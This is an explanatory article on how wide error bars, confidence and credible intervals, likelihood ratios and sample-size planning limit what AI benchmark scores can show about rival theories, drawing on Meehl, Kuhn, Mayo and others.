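# Wide error bars and rival explanations in AI measurement

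## What it means for a measurement to agree with a theory

A measurement agrees with a theory when the theory's predicted value lies inside the range of values that the measurement leaves plausible. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers constantly rely on this kind of agreement when they compare a system's test score with some account of how the system works or how fast such systems improve. When the range is wide, the score may fit several theories that contradict one another, which makes it a poor reason to prefer any of them.

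Most of the scores come from benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers treat the score as a stand-in for some broader ability. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, give the example of GSM8K, which uses grade-school word problems to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning and counts an answer as right if it exactly matches the correct one. Benchmark builders seldom report how wide the range around a score is. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, complained that most question-and-answer tests of language models lacked error bars. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmark papers from leading conferences and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

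### One hundred questions

Suppose long testing has established that a company's old language model answers 64% of a certain kind of question correctly. The company trains a new model by a new method, and an evaluator asks it 100 questions of that kind. The new model gets 70 right.

Three people at the company have different theories about the new method. One thinks it did nothing, so the new model's accuracy is still 64%. Another thinks it raised accuracy by 6 points, to 70%, and the third thinks it raised accuracy by 12 points, to 76%. Each figure is a prediction, meaning a value that the theory implies for the measurement and that its holder could have written down before seeing the result.

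The 70% is an estimate. What the company wants to know is the share of all questions of this kind that the model would get right, and nobody can ask all of them. In the words of *evalci* (2026), a paper that introduces a software library for analysing such tests, the result is "a noisy estimate of an underlying population quantity". The standard error measures the noise: it is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value that chance alone produces. For a share of correct answers it is easy to work out. Each question is like the toss of a biased coin that comes up "correct" with probability p, and the variance of one toss is p(1 − p). Averaging over n independent tosses divides the variance by n, and the square root of the result is the standard error:

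standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.70 × 0.30/100) ≈ 0.046, or 4.6 percentage points.

Over many repetitions, the estimates would form roughly a bell curve around the true value, and 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard errors of its centre. A band of 1.96 × 4.6 ≈ 9 points either side of 70% runs from about 61% to 79%.

All three predictions fall inside the band. A model whose true accuracy is 64% would get 70 or more right on about one such test in eight, and a model whose true accuracy is 76% would get 70 or fewer right on about one in ten, so neither result would be surprising. The evaluator therefore cannot tell the company whether its new method had no effect or twice the effect the middle theory predicts.

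Now suppose the evaluator had asked 10,000 questions and the model had again answered 70% correctly. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so asking a hundred times as many makes it ten times smaller, about 0.46 percentage points. The band then runs from 69.1% to 70.9%. The predictions of 64% and 76% are each about 13 standard errors from the result, so two of the three theories have failed.

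The calculation assumes that the questions are a sample from a larger set. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in 2026 by the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions. If someone cares only about those 100 questions, and the model gives the same answers every time, the 70% score is exact and needs no error band. But theories about AI almost always concern the wider universe of questions.

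### What the 95% refers to

Statisticians call the range from 61% to 79% a 95% confidence interval, and the name misleads people. The 95% describes the method used to compute the interval. If evaluators repeatedly drew fresh sets of 100 questions and computed an interval from each, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true accuracy. The interval from 61% to 79% either contains it or does not. Jerzy Neyman, who worked out the theory in the 1930s, asked whether a particular interval has a 95% probability of containing the true value once the data have been seen, and answered "obviously in the negative" (quoted in Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2015, *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*).

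They also give a deliberately silly procedure that uses two independent observations of some quantity. If the first is larger than the second, the procedure reports an interval containing every number; otherwise it reports an empty one. Half of these intervals contain the true value, so this is a valid 50% confidence procedure. Yet nobody looking at either interval would say that it has a 50% chance of containing the true value. Reading the confidence level as the chance that a particular interval is right is a very common mistake. A systematic review, *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, found it in every population that researchers had investigated, including people with long experience and substantial education.

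A 95% credible interval can be read the way people want: it contains the true value with 95% probability. But the analyst has to supply a prior distribution, which records how plausible each value was before the test. Suppose an evaluator starts by treating every accuracy from 0% to 100% as equally plausible. After 70 correct answers out of 100, the 95% credible interval runs from about 60% to 78%. With the same test result, an evaluator who starts with beliefs equivalent to having already seen 60 correct answers out of 100 gets an interval from about 58% to 71%, which excludes the theory that predicts 76%.

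With the even-handed prior, the credible interval nearly coincides with the confidence interval. So for a simple share of correct answers, treating either one as a range of plausible values does little harm, and "uncertainty band" can refer to both. Morey and colleagues would object to making this a general rule, because in some problems a valid confidence interval leaves out almost every reasonable value.

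Even the long-run guarantee is only approximate in small tests. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tens of thousands of small tests of models whose true accuracy they had set, and counted how often the usual interval contained it. At 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The formula fails completely at the extremes. A model that answers 20 out of 20 questions correctly gets a standard error of zero, which would mean that its accuracy is known exactly. For simple tests, they recommend either the credible interval or Wilson's adjusted confidence interval. In the invented case, Wilson's method also gives about 60% to 78%, so all three theories still agree with the measurement.

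Lying inside the band supports a theory less than it may seem to. Morey and colleagues borrow the term "fallacy of acceptance" for the step from "this value is in the interval" to "this value is warranted". Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) similarly note in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that a result which fits a hypothesis well often shows only that the data cannot discriminate among many competing hypotheses. Still, the estimate itself fits the data best and the fit worsens towards the edges of the band, so after 100 questions the theory that predicts 70% has a small advantage over the other two.

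A theory is not necessarily refuted when its prediction falls outside the interval. Greenland and colleagues stress that the interval rests on a whole set of assumptions, including that the data came from something like a random sample and that nobody chose to present this analysis because of its result. When the result from 10,000 questions conflicts with the prediction of 76%, the error could lie in the prediction or in any of those assumptions.

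### Theories that adjust to the data

Each of the three theories at the company predicts a single number, but many theories have free parameters, which are quantities that a theory leaves open and its users set by looking at the data. A fourth colleague might say that the new method adds some fixed number of points, and that the test will show how many. This theory agrees with a score of 70%, but it would have agreed equally well with 66% or 90%, so the test did nothing to check it.

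Free parameters matter a great deal in AI because many forecasts rely on scaling laws. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines these as systematic relationships between a model's performance and its size, or the amount of time, data or computing power used to train or run it. Researchers fit the free parameters in a scaling law to the results of existing models, then use the formula to forecast the performance of larger ones. In a simple version, accuracy rises by a constant number of points with every tenfold increase in computing power, and the starting level and the size of the step are both free. The scores of any two models that used different amounts of computing power determine both parameters, and the resulting line passes exactly through those scores, whatever they are. Testing the formula therefore requires a third model, and if each score has an error bar of nine points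 either way, the third score must be far from the line before anyone can be sure that it doesn't fit.

Real scaling laws have faced much harder tests than that. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the relationship between computing power and performance has held across a millionfold range of model sizes. It also calls scaling laws "empirical regularities, not mathematical guarantees" and says they may break down at scales beyond current experience.

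### Errors that more questions do not remove

So far the only source of error has been random sampling. JCGM, the international committee that maintains the standard vocabulary of measurement, distinguishes two components of error by how they behave when someone repeats a measurement. Random error "varies in an unpredictable manner", while systematic error "remains constant or varies in a predictable manner". Averaging repeated measurements reduces random error but not systematic error.

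Which errors average out depends on what the evaluator repeats. Training starts from random weights (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and usually goes through the data in random order. A training seed is the number that fixes these random choices, and two models that differ only in their seeds can get different scores. In the invented case, the company wants to judge its new training method but has trained only one model with it. Asking that model 10,000 questions measures its accuracy precisely, but doesn't rule out that the method is worthless and the seed was lucky. To rule that out, the company would have to train more models with different seeds.

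A similar difficulty arises with the prompt, which is the text the evaluator gives the model, including the instructions, the question format and perhaps some worked examples. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government bodies that evaluate AI, warns that a prompt that works badly for a model reveals little about what the model could do with a suitable one. If the evaluator uses one unsuitable prompt throughout, it handicaps the model on every question, so adding more questions doesn't correct the problem.

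A faulty answer key can do more damage, because it can make a precise test reject a true theory. Suppose the third colleague is right that the new model solves 76% of the questions, but the key is wrong for 8% of them, so the model's correct answers to those questions earn no credit. The expected score is then 0.76 × 0.92, or just under 70%. With 100 questions, the error band around that score is wide enough to include 76%, but with 10,000 it is not, and the evaluator rejects the true theory. Errors can also raise scores. NAAIMES notes that a system trained on a benchmark's contents may score higher than it would on unseen questions. A model with a true accuracy of 64% might therefore also score 70%.

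Even widely used benchmarks can have faulty answer keys. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 very hard questions from many fields. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a check of the whole set by subject experts with help from AI models. The experts passed 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143, and could not determine whether the remaining 689 were valid. The researchers then ran leading models on the text-only questions in the old and new versions, five times per question, and accuracy rose by 7 to 10 points on average. Gemini 3 Pro went from 40.4% to 48.2%. With some two thousand questions, the standard-error formula gives a band of only about two points either way around such a score, so the correction moved the result several times further than the band would suggest.

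The correction also changed some models' scores more than others. DeepSeek-V3.2 rose from 24.9% to 36.4%, which cut its distance from Gemini 3 Pro from 15.5 points to 11.8. A systematic error therefore need not cancel when researchers compare two models on the same test. The size of these shifts is somewhat uncertain, because Zhai and colleagues used models' own answers to help find suspect questions, and an answer key revised this way may be biased towards the answers that models tend to give. That bias would also be a systematic error, and the standard error would not show it either.

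The company's evaluator can truthfully report that 70 correct answers out of 100 agree with the theory of a 6-point gain, but they also agree with the theory of no gain. To choose between the two, the company has to compare how probable the result was under each theory, which statisticians express as a likelihood ratio, and ask whether some constant error could have produced the same score. Fitted scaling laws, trends across released models and safety tests raise the same question of when agreement with a measurement favours one theory over its rivals.

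## Why agreement within a wide band is weak support

Scientists argued about how much agreement with a measurement is worth long before anyone tested a language model, and the historian of science Thomas Kuhn took up the question in a 1961 paper on measurement in physics. Bokulich and Bocchi, in *Kuhn's '5th Law of Thermodynamics'*, trace the argument back to a laboratory joke about a fifth law of thermodynamics: "no experiment gives quite the expected numerical result". A real pendulum swings through air on a string that has weight and stretches a little, but the simplest theory of the pendulum ignores all of this. Instruments also measure to fewer decimal places than a theorist can calculate. Exact agreement therefore never happens, and scientists settle for what Kuhn called "reasonable agreement".

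What counts as reasonable agreement between theory and measurement depends on the field and the period. Spectroscopists, who study the wavelengths of light that substances emit or absorb, expected the two to match in the first six or eight digits. Theorists of stellar brightness were often content to be right within a factor of ten. The standards differed because the two fields' theories contained different approximations and their instruments made different errors. As theories and instruments improve, a gap that one generation accepted can become an anomaly for the next. Uranus eventually strayed from its predicted orbit by more than astronomers could attribute to error, and their search for the cause led to Neptune. Students mostly learn the current standard from textbooks, which, according to *Kuhn and Measurement*, show them which measurements count as reasonable agreement.

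A field's standard of accuracy shows how much error its members tolerate, but not how many rival theories would also meet it. Very few wrong formulas will reproduce a wavelength to eight digits, but many could give the brightness of a star to within a factor of ten.

Kuhn also saw that scientists judge their instruments partly by whether the results agree with theory, which can make the agreement circular. Bokulich and Bocchi use the speed of light to show how much depends on corrections. In 1929 the Berkeley physicist Raymond Birge compared three measurements. Albert Michelson's rotating mirror had given 299,796 km/s, with an error of 4. Two electrical methods had given 299,700 and 299,710, each with an error of 30, so they agreed with each other and disagreed with Michelson. Birge reworked the data behind the 299,710 and got 299,790, with an error of 10. The modern value is 299,792.458,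 so his correction improved the result, and the two electrical results that had agreed were both wrong by about three times their stated error. But a physicist who keeps correcting until the numbers match will get agreement whether or not the numbers are right.

### How better measurement can make a test easier

In *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics* (1967), the psychologist Paul Meehl argued that better measurement makes a theory's test harder to pass in physics but easier to pass in psychology.

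A physical theory usually predicts a number, or at least the shape of a curve. Physicists measure the quantity and check whether the result differs from the prediction by more than the measurement error. A better instrument reduces that error, so the prediction has to be closer to the true value to pass the test.

A psychological theory more often predicts only that one group will score higher than another. The psychologist then tests the null hypothesis that there is no difference (or a difference in the wrong direction). If the observed difference is statistically significant (larger than chance alone would plausibly produce), the psychologist rejects the null hypothesis and counts this as support for the theory. A better instrument or a larger sample can detect smaller differences, so the theory passes more easily.

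This would do little harm if groups were often exactly equal, but Meehl thought they almost never were. He and David Lykken analysed data on more than 55,000 Minnesota high school seniors, covering 45 miscellaneous variables such as birth order, religious preference and interest in woodworking, and found that 91% of the possible pairs were significantly related. A father's religion, for example, can be related to how fast his child names colours, because religion goes with social class, and social class goes with vocabulary and the wish to please a teacher. Meehl later called this background of small, real and uninteresting relationships the "crud factor".

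Suppose one urn holds every possible theory in some part of psychology and another holds every possible experiment. Someone draws one of each at random and claims that the theory predicts a higher score for the experimental group, though the theory has nothing to do with the experiment. Some difference nearly always exists, and it is as likely to go one way as the other, so a perfectly sensitive experiment would "confirm" half of all such worthless theories. Meehl compared this to a weather theory that correctly predicts rain on 17 April in a place where it rains on half the days in April.

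The company with the new training method, whose old model scored 64%, can show both sides of the paradox. Suppose the new method has no real merit, but any change in training shifts accuracy slightly, by one point up or one point down with equal probability. One colleague predicts only that accuracy will rise, and claims success if the score beats 64% by more than luck would produce one time in twenty. Another predicts 70%, and claims success if 70% lies inside the 95% band around the score. Their chances of success are roughly these:

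| Questions asked | "Accuracy will rise" | "Accuracy will be 70%" |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6% | 76% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 5% |
| 10,000 | 34% | almost zero |
| 100,000 | 50% | almost zero |

As the number of questions grows, a false theory's chance of passing with a vague prediction rises towards Meehl's one half, while its chance of passing with an exact prediction falls towards zero. With only 100 questions, though, the exact prediction is much easier to pass. A theory gains no support from making a precise prediction until the measurement is precise enough to show when that prediction is wrong.

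Meehl admitted that the argument is less convincing for true experiments, in which the researcher assigns people to groups at random, because the stray differences should be smaller there. The argument also applies only to a single prediction. A worthless theory would correctly predict the direction of ten independent differences only about once in a thousand tries, but predictions drawn from one theory and tested on similar people are seldom independent.

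The statistician Andrew Gelman (2026), in *OK, I reread that classic paper by Paul Meehl, and*, accepts Meehl's diagnosis but doesn't think psychologists should respond by building physics-like models, since any such model of human behaviour will be a gross oversimplification. He would have them build the best models they can and replace them as new data reveal faults. A reader commenting under the post objects instead that a directional prediction can be a demanding test if people seriously expect the opposite direction, and that more data make it more demanding. Physical theories also predict ranges, though very narrow ones, because they often contain constants that have to be estimated. On this view, a prediction should be judged by how many otherwise plausible results it rules out.

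Meehl had moved in the same direction by 1990, when *Appraising and Amending Theories* returned to the example of weather forecasting. A theory that predicts some rain next April is uninteresting. A theory that correctly names the five rainy days is interesting, and one that also gives the amount of rain for each day is very interesting, because without the theory such a success would be what Meehl calls a "damn strange coincidence".

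A narrow prediction that just misses can therefore support its theory more than a wide prediction that succeeds. Meehl wanted researchers to compare the size of an error with the *Spielraum*, the range of values that anyone would have considered reasonable beforehand. Suppose that before the company's test any accuracy from 50% to 90% seemed possible. One theory predicts more than 64%, another predicts between 69% and 71%, and a very precise test gives 72%. Only the first prediction is correct, but it would have been correct over 26 of the 40 points in the range. Meehl would keep working on the second theory, because its prediction covered only 2 points and missed by 1.

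That judgement also matters after a failure, because a prediction never follows from a theory alone. It also depends on assumptions about the test. Robinson, Williams and colleagues, in *A case study on the challenges of theory testing in psychology*, imagine testing whether coffee makes people alert by having them play a game that needs both alertness and steady hands. Coffee drinkers do worse because they are jittery, so the fault is in the game, not the theory. Meehl thought it reasonable to defend a theory this way if it had already made risky predictions and come close. A theory with no such record is probably not worth defending.

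### What a good fit leaves out

Psychologists often support a theory with free parameters by setting those parameters to match the data, then showing that the theory's curve runs close to the data. Roberts and Pashler objected to this habit in *How persuasive is a good fit?* (2000). A close fit leaves out three things that a reader needs to know. The first is how flexible the theory is, meaning which results it could not have fitted. The second is how variable the data are, and so how firmly they rule out those results. The third is how likely other results were in the first place, since the theory might have been able to fit any plausible result.

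Roberts and Pashler compared four cases in which a theory fits the data, with the theory and the data each either tight or loose. A tight theory allows few outcomes, and tight data have small error bars. Their diagrams plot two measures against each other, but one measure is enough to work out how easily the fit could have come about.

Take the company's test again, and suppose that every score from 50% to 90% is equally likely beforehand. The tight theory allows an accuracy of 69% to 71%, and the loose theory allows 60% to 80%. Tight data have an error band of one point either side, and loose data a band of nine points, about what 100 questions give. A theory fits if any value it allows lies inside the band. With the tight theory and tight data, the score has to land between 68% and 72%, which is 4 points out of 40. A theory that had nothing to do with the truth would therefore fit this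 often:

| | Tight data | Loose data |
|---|---|---|
| Tight theory | 10% | 50% |
| Loose theory | 55% | 95% |

Agreement gives strong support only when the theory and the data are both tight. Improving just one helps little. Even with thousands of extra questions, the loose theory will still fit more than half the time if it is irrelevant. Sharpening the prediction helps about as little if the test stays at 100 questions.

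The table assumes that any score from 50% to 90% was possible. If everybody already knew the score would be close to 70%, perhaps because ten similar models had scored about that, even the tight theory with the tight data would have passed a trivial test. The strength of a test therefore depends on how likely the forbidden outcomes were, as well as how many there were. A theory that forbids every score below 50% rules out half the scale, but nobody expected a score there.

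Flexible theories have another advantage when data are noisy. Pitt and Myung, in *When a good fit can be bad* (2002), point out that choosing the model with the closest fit would be reasonable if measurements contained no error. But real measurements contain error, and a flexible enough formula can fit the noise in one data set along with any underlying pattern. It may then fit that data set better than the true theory does but predict the next one less accurately. Statisticians can correct for this with a numerical penalty for flexibility.

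Roberts and Pashler proposed a different procedure. The researcher first works out what the theory rules out, whatever values its parameters take, and then checks how firmly the actual results agree with those limits. The last step is to ask whether other plausible results would have contradicted the theory, given the noise in the data. They also claimed to know of no theory supported mainly by good fits that had led to demonstrable progress. Psychologists do not seem to have been persuaded. Looking back in *Thorstein Veblen and Experimental Psychology*, Roberts wrote that the practice of supporting theories with good fits continued, and recalled that he and Pashler had thought of it as what Richard Feynman called cargo-cult science, which looks like science but isn't.

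### Whether the test would have exposed an error

The philosopher Deborah Mayo similarly argues that data support a claim to the extent that the claim has passed a severe test. A claim passes a severe test when the data fit it and the test would probably have given a worse fit if the claim were false.

After the company's first test of 100 questions, the claim of a 6-point gain meets only the first condition. If the method did nothing, a test of that size would still produce a band that includes 70% about three times in four, so it had roughly a one-in-four chance of exposing the error. A test of 10,000 questions would almost certainly have exposed it.

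Mayo also holds that severity depends on more than the data and the hypothesis. Mayo (2018), in *Falsification, Pseudoscience, Induction*, credits Karl Popper, who made falsification the mark of science, with seeing that no formal logic of confirmation could capture severity. Judging it also requires knowing how the hypothesis came about, and in particular whether someone adjusted it to escape refutation. Suppose the company's evaluator tried five prompts, got five different scores and reported the one closest to 70%. The reported score and the claim would be the same as in an honest single test, but the claim would have had five chances to pass. Someone using Roberts and Pashler's table would miss this unless they knew about the other four prompts.

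The second condition is hard to apply to broad theories. It requires knowing how probable a good fit would be if the claim were false, and a broad claim can be false in many ways. "Accuracy rose by 6 points" is narrow enough. But "Accuracy rose because the method teaches the model to check its work" would be false if the gain came from the model seeing some of the questions in training, and testing it on more such questions would not reveal that. The claim that accuracy rose may then have passed a severe test while the explanation has hardly been tested. Meehl complained in 1967 that psychologists overlooked this distinction when they transferred their confidence in a statistical difference to the theory that had led them to expect it.

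### Two defences of weaker tests

In 2002 Joseph Rodgers and David Rowe answered Roberts and Pashler in *Psychological Review*, arguing that theory development should begin, though not end, with good fits. Roberts and Pashler replied in the same volume. Rodgers and Rowe are surely right on the narrow point. A theory that cannot fit the existing data even with the most favourable parameters has a serious problem, and it makes sense to check this before designing an elaborate experiment. Early research also often has no sharp prediction to test. Oberauer and Lewandowsky (2019) separate discovery-oriented research, which uses a theory as a loose guide to where interesting effects might be, from research that tests what the theory strictly implies.

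Treating a good fit as a first step changes when a researcher should ask for one, but hardly changes how much it supports a theory. A first step is useful if it eliminates theories. Tight data will eliminate many, including some flexible ones. With loose data, irrelevant theories passed 50% or 95% of the time in the example above, so passing would barely distinguish a theory from its competitors. This defence therefore works best where measurement is already good, and it doesn't answer Roberts and Pashler's objection to resting the case for a theory on its fit.

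In 2022, Wilson, Harris and Wixted used Meehl's paradox to argue against the usual advice to collect larger samples. If nuisance factors produce small effects everywhere, a large enough study will always find a significant effect. These effects will be real, so they are true positives statistically, but many will have nothing to do with the theory that predicted them. The literature will then fill up with results that are false positives as tests of theory. Wilson, Harris and Wixted concluded that research aimed at testing theories has an optimal sample size.

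Their conclusion holds in the company's case if the company predicts only that accuracy will rise. Suppose one method adds 6 points, while worthless ones shift accuracy by a point in either direction. With 100 questions, the good method passes about six times as often as a worthless one. With 1,000 questions it passes eleven times as often, because the test now nearly always detects the real gain and still misses most of the trivial ones. But the ratio falls to three with 10,000 questions and to two with 100,000, so past a certain point, measuring more precisely makes a pass weaker evidence that the method works.

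A more precise prediction can fix this without a smaller sample. *The N-Pact Factor* (2014), a study of sample sizes in psychology journals, argues that if a hypothesis passes too easily in a large study, the hypothesis is too imprecise, and psychologists should develop theories that make riskier predictions. Suppose someone predicts a gain of exactly 6 points. If the method really delivers that gain, the prediction will pass about 95% of the time, however many questions the company asks. As the number of questions grows, a worthless method's chance of passing drops from 76% to 5% and then to almost zero.

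Wilson, Harris and Wixted accept that larger samples are always better when the aim is to learn the size of an effect, as it usually is when measuring a model's accuracy. Their warning applies when someone treats any detectable improvement as evidence for a theory of why it happened. In *Credibility in Social and Personality Psychology*, Wilson and Wixted later propose concentrating on checking findings that have become influential, especially implausible ones. That would save money, but repeating a vague test on a larger sample would not make the test more precise about what the theory predicts.

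Gelman's doubt about physics-like models remains, since few theories of human behaviour or of language models can justify predicting a gain of exactly 6 points. But they may not need to, because Meehl recommended predicting a range, or the shape of a relationship, when a theory couldn't give an exact value. The company could predict that accuracy will rise by at least 3 points, which would exclude the one-point nuisance effects. Adding questions would then make the test harder for a worthless method to pass.

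## How precise a measurement must be to separate two theories

Three theories agree with the new model's score of 70 correct answers out of 100, but the company's evaluator can still compare how probable each theory makes that score. The score is 2.2 times as probable if the model's true accuracy is 70% as it is if the accuracy is 64%. Given this likelihood ratio, someone who had thought those two theories equally likely should now give the theory of a 6-point gain a probability of about 69%.

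The evaluator can also work out, before asking a single question, how large a ratio a test is likely to produce.

### The separation between two predictions

Suppose two theories predict values a distance D apart, and the measurement's error follows a bell curve with standard error s. The separation between the theories is

d = D/s.

On the 100-question test, the predictions of 64% and 70% are 6 points apart and the standard error is 4.6 points, so the gap is 1.3 standard errors.

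Under a theory that predicts the value m, the probability of a result x is proportional to exp(−(x − m)²/2s²). Suppose one of the two theories is true. The result lands z standard errors from its prediction, where z varies from test to test with an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. If z is positive when the result falls on the rival's side, the result lies d − z standard errors from the rival's prediction. Dividing the first probability by the second and taking the natural logarithm gives

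ln(likelihood ratio) = (d − z)²/2 − z²/2 = d²/2 − dz.

Since z averages zero, the expected logarithm is d²/2. The natural logarithm of 10 is 2.30, so an expected ratio of 10 to 1 (in this logarithmic sense) requires d²/2 = 2.30, which makes d about 2.15.

Half of all tests planned this way fall short of 10 to 1. *Using evidence to make decisions* (2020) calls the logarithm of the ratio the weight of evidence and describes it as "just another statistic", which may come out differently if someone repeats the experiment. The weight's standard deviation is d, which at a separation of 2.15 is almost as large as its average. About two thirds of tests give ratios between 1.2 to 1 and 86 to 1, and one in seven favours the false theory.

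An evaluator who wants an 80% chance of reaching 10 to 1 has to allow for measurement error that favours the false theory. In 80% of tests z is below 0.84, so the requirement becomes d²/2 − 0.84d = 2.30, and d rises to about 3.15. At that separation, only one test in 17 favours the false theory at all.

Alan Turing worked with the same quantities during the Second World War. Good, his main statistical assistant in 1941, recalls in *A. M. Turing's statistical work in World War II* (1979) that Turing judged a codebreaking procedure in advance by its expected weight of evidence. Turing also found that if the weight follows a bell curve, its variance must be twice its mean, as it is here, where the variance is d² and the mean is d²/2. Good calls the variance in radar work "disconcertingly large" and adds that the codebreakers had the same trouble.

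### Two predictions inside one band

The formula also limits what a measurement can do when it agrees with both theories. If both predictions lie inside the 95% band, neither is more than 1.96 standard errors from the result. The logarithm of the ratio is half the difference between the two squared distances, counted in standard errors. That difference is largest when the result hits one prediction exactly and the other prediction sits at the edge of the band, so

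ln(likelihood ratio) ≤ (1.96² − 0²)/2 = 1.92, and the ratio is at most e^1.92 ≈ 6.8.

If two exact predictions both lie inside a 95% band, the data favor one over the other by at most about 6.8 to 1, and usually by less. This limit is the same for any number of questions, but a larger sample helps by narrowing the band until one of the predictions falls outside it. A 99% band is wider, so its limit is higher, at 28 to 1. Both limits assume a bell curve with the same standard error under both theories, which is only roughly true of test scores.

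Several weak results can together separate two theories. In *Weight of Evidence*, Good adds the weight of evidence to the initial log-odds of a theory (the logarithm of its odds) to get the final log-odds. Weights from separate results can be added together if the results are independent under each theory. Good gives the example of a die that may be fair or may be loaded to show a six one time in three. Each six doubles the odds that it is loaded, and any other number multiplies those odds by four fifths. A single throw is weak evidence, but if the die is loaded, the expected weight of evidence after about 28 throws is enough to multiply the odds by 10.

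If the company ran three tests, each with 100 fresh questions, and got 70 correct answers every time, the ratio favoring the 70% theory over the 64% theory would be 2.2 × 2.2 × 2.2, or about 11 to 1. One test with 210 correct answers out of 300 gives the same ratio. But three tests that share a faulty answer key are not independent, and multiplying their ratios would count the same error as evidence three times.

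### How many questions this takes

Rearranging the standard-error formula for a share of correct answers gives the number of questions needed for a separation of d:

n = p(1 − p)(d/D)².

At 70% accuracy, p(1 − p) is 0.21. The counts are then roughly these:

| Gap between predictions | Even chance of reaching 10 to 1 | 80% chance of reaching 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 100 | 210 |
| 6 points | 270 | 580 |
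| 5 points | 390 | 830 |
| 2 points | 2,400 | 5,200 |
| 1 point | 9,700 | 20,800 |

Halving the gap between two theories' predictions quadruples the number of questions needed to tell them apart. With 100 questions, the company would have an even chance of telling apart theories that differ by 10 points, but its theories differ by 6. The table assumes that the company already knows its old model's accuracy. If it had to measure both models on separate sets of questions, each set would need to be about twice as large. Giving both models the same questions and comparing their results question by question usually takes fewer.

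Evaluators more often plan a test around its minimum detectable effect, the smallest true difference that the test would have a good chance, usually 80%, of finding statistically significant at the 5% level. A result must lie at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant, and the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors larger for that to happen 80% of the time, so the minimum detectable effect is 2.80 standard errors. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point difference between two models takes 969 questions under plausible assumptions about how much their scores vary. An 80% chance of evidence favoring the correct theory by at least 10 to 1 would take about a quarter more questions.

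A second example in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* has 198 questions and a minimum detectable effect of 13.2 points. Having each model answer every question ten times lowers that to 7.5 points. Under the same assumptions, no number of repeated answers would lower it below 6.6 points, because the remaining variation comes from which questions the test happens to include.

A researcher who reports a statistically significant result as a discovery may have weaker evidence than the word "significant" suggests. If a test has 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting the effect it was planned for) and its result only just reaches significance, the likelihood ratio favours the planned effect over no effect by less than 5 to 1.

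Many published comparisons don't meet even the ordinary standard for power. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) found that for several tasks in GLUE, then a popular language-processing benchmark, most attempted comparisons with the best existing models lacked adequate power. In machine translation, typical test sets of 2,000 sentences gave about 75% power to detect a difference of one point in BLEU, a score based on overlap with human translations. More recently, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) concludes that many published benchmark comparisons cannot support the distinctions their tables imply, and recommends estimating the variation with a small pilot run before running a full test.

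Even benchmarks in the same collection can differ greatly in how small a difference between models they can reliably detect. *MedHELM* (2025), which tests language models on medical tasks, reports each benchmark's minimum detectable effect, averaged over pairs drawn from nine models. These averages range from 0.008 on one benchmark to 0.087 on another. A difference of 0.05 between two models would be easy to detect on the first but quite likely to be missed on the second.

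Leaderboards need still more data, because each extra comparison is another chance to mistake luck for a real difference. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of language models that stand in for survey respondents, ranks 37 models, which makes 666 pairs. With a sample of 100, the minimum detectable effect for a single planned comparison is 0.28 standard deviations. It rises to 0.48 after a correction that holds the chance of any false alarm across all the pairs to 5%. Detecting an effect of 0.28 with that correction would take a sample about three times as large. The audit's gaps between models were well above 0.48, so its ranking is more reliable than most would be.

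### Rivals that allow a range of values

So far each theory has made one exact prediction. A theory with a free parameter allows many values, so its probability for the observed result is an average over all of them, weighted by how plausible each value was beforehand. The ratio of the two theories' probabilities for the observed result is called a Bayes factor.

Suppose the company's middle theory predicts 70%, while a rival allows any accuracy from 45% to 95% and treats them all as equally plausible. The rival spreads its probability evenly over 50 points, so it gives each point 1/50. The exact theory concentrates its probability around 70%, where the bell curve has a height of 1/(s√(2π)) per point. If the score is exactly 70%, the Bayes factor is therefore

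50/(s√(2π)) ≈ 20/s, with s in points.

With a standard error of 10 points (about 20 questions), a score that exactly matches a theory's prediction favors that theory over its flexible rival by only 2 to 1. With a standard error of 2 points (about 525 questions), the same match favors it by 10 to 1. These odds quantify Roberts and Pashler's complaint about flexible theories, because the score counts against the rival even though the rival fits it perfectly.

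At a standard error of 2 points, the exact theory stays ahead of the flexible rival unless its prediction misses by more than 4.3 points. Meehl likewise thought a near miss could deserve credit. More data increase this lead slowly, because the ratio grows with the square root of the number of questions, whereas it would grow exponentially against a rival that made an exact but wrong prediction. Even with 10,000 questions, an exact hit favors the theory over the flexible rival by only about 43 to 1.

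The weak point is the choice of weights. If everyone already expected a score between 60% and 80%, the rival's range should be 20 points wide, and the ratio falls from 10 to 1 to 4 to 1 even though the data are the same. *A Fully Specified Bayes Factor Range for Hypothesis Testing and Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) addresses this problem in process tracing, a method for testing explanations of particular historical or political cases. Its running example has a Bayes factor of 20.67 if all the rival's values get equal weight, but only 2.73 under the weights that favour the rival most. The paper's standard is at least 20 on the first calculation and more than 1 on the second.

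That second requirement is too strict for the company. The weights that favour the rival most would put all the probability on the observed score, and the exact theory can never do better than a rival that predicted that score exactly, so no measurement could count against a theory that allows every score. It seems better to report how the Bayes factor changes across several ranges that someone could have defended before the test.

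Fixing the weights in advance also answers a well-known objection to likelihood ratios. If someone draws the ace of diamonds from an ordinary-looking pack, the draw favours the theory that all 52 cards are aces of diamonds over the theory that the pack is normal by 52 to 1, because the first theory made that card certain. *Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt* (2014) quotes the statistician Richard Royall describing the objection that, by this reasoning, we will always claim strong evidence that a normal pack is not normal. Royall replied that the evidence is strong, and that anyone who remains unconvinced already had good reason to doubt that the pack was a trick one.

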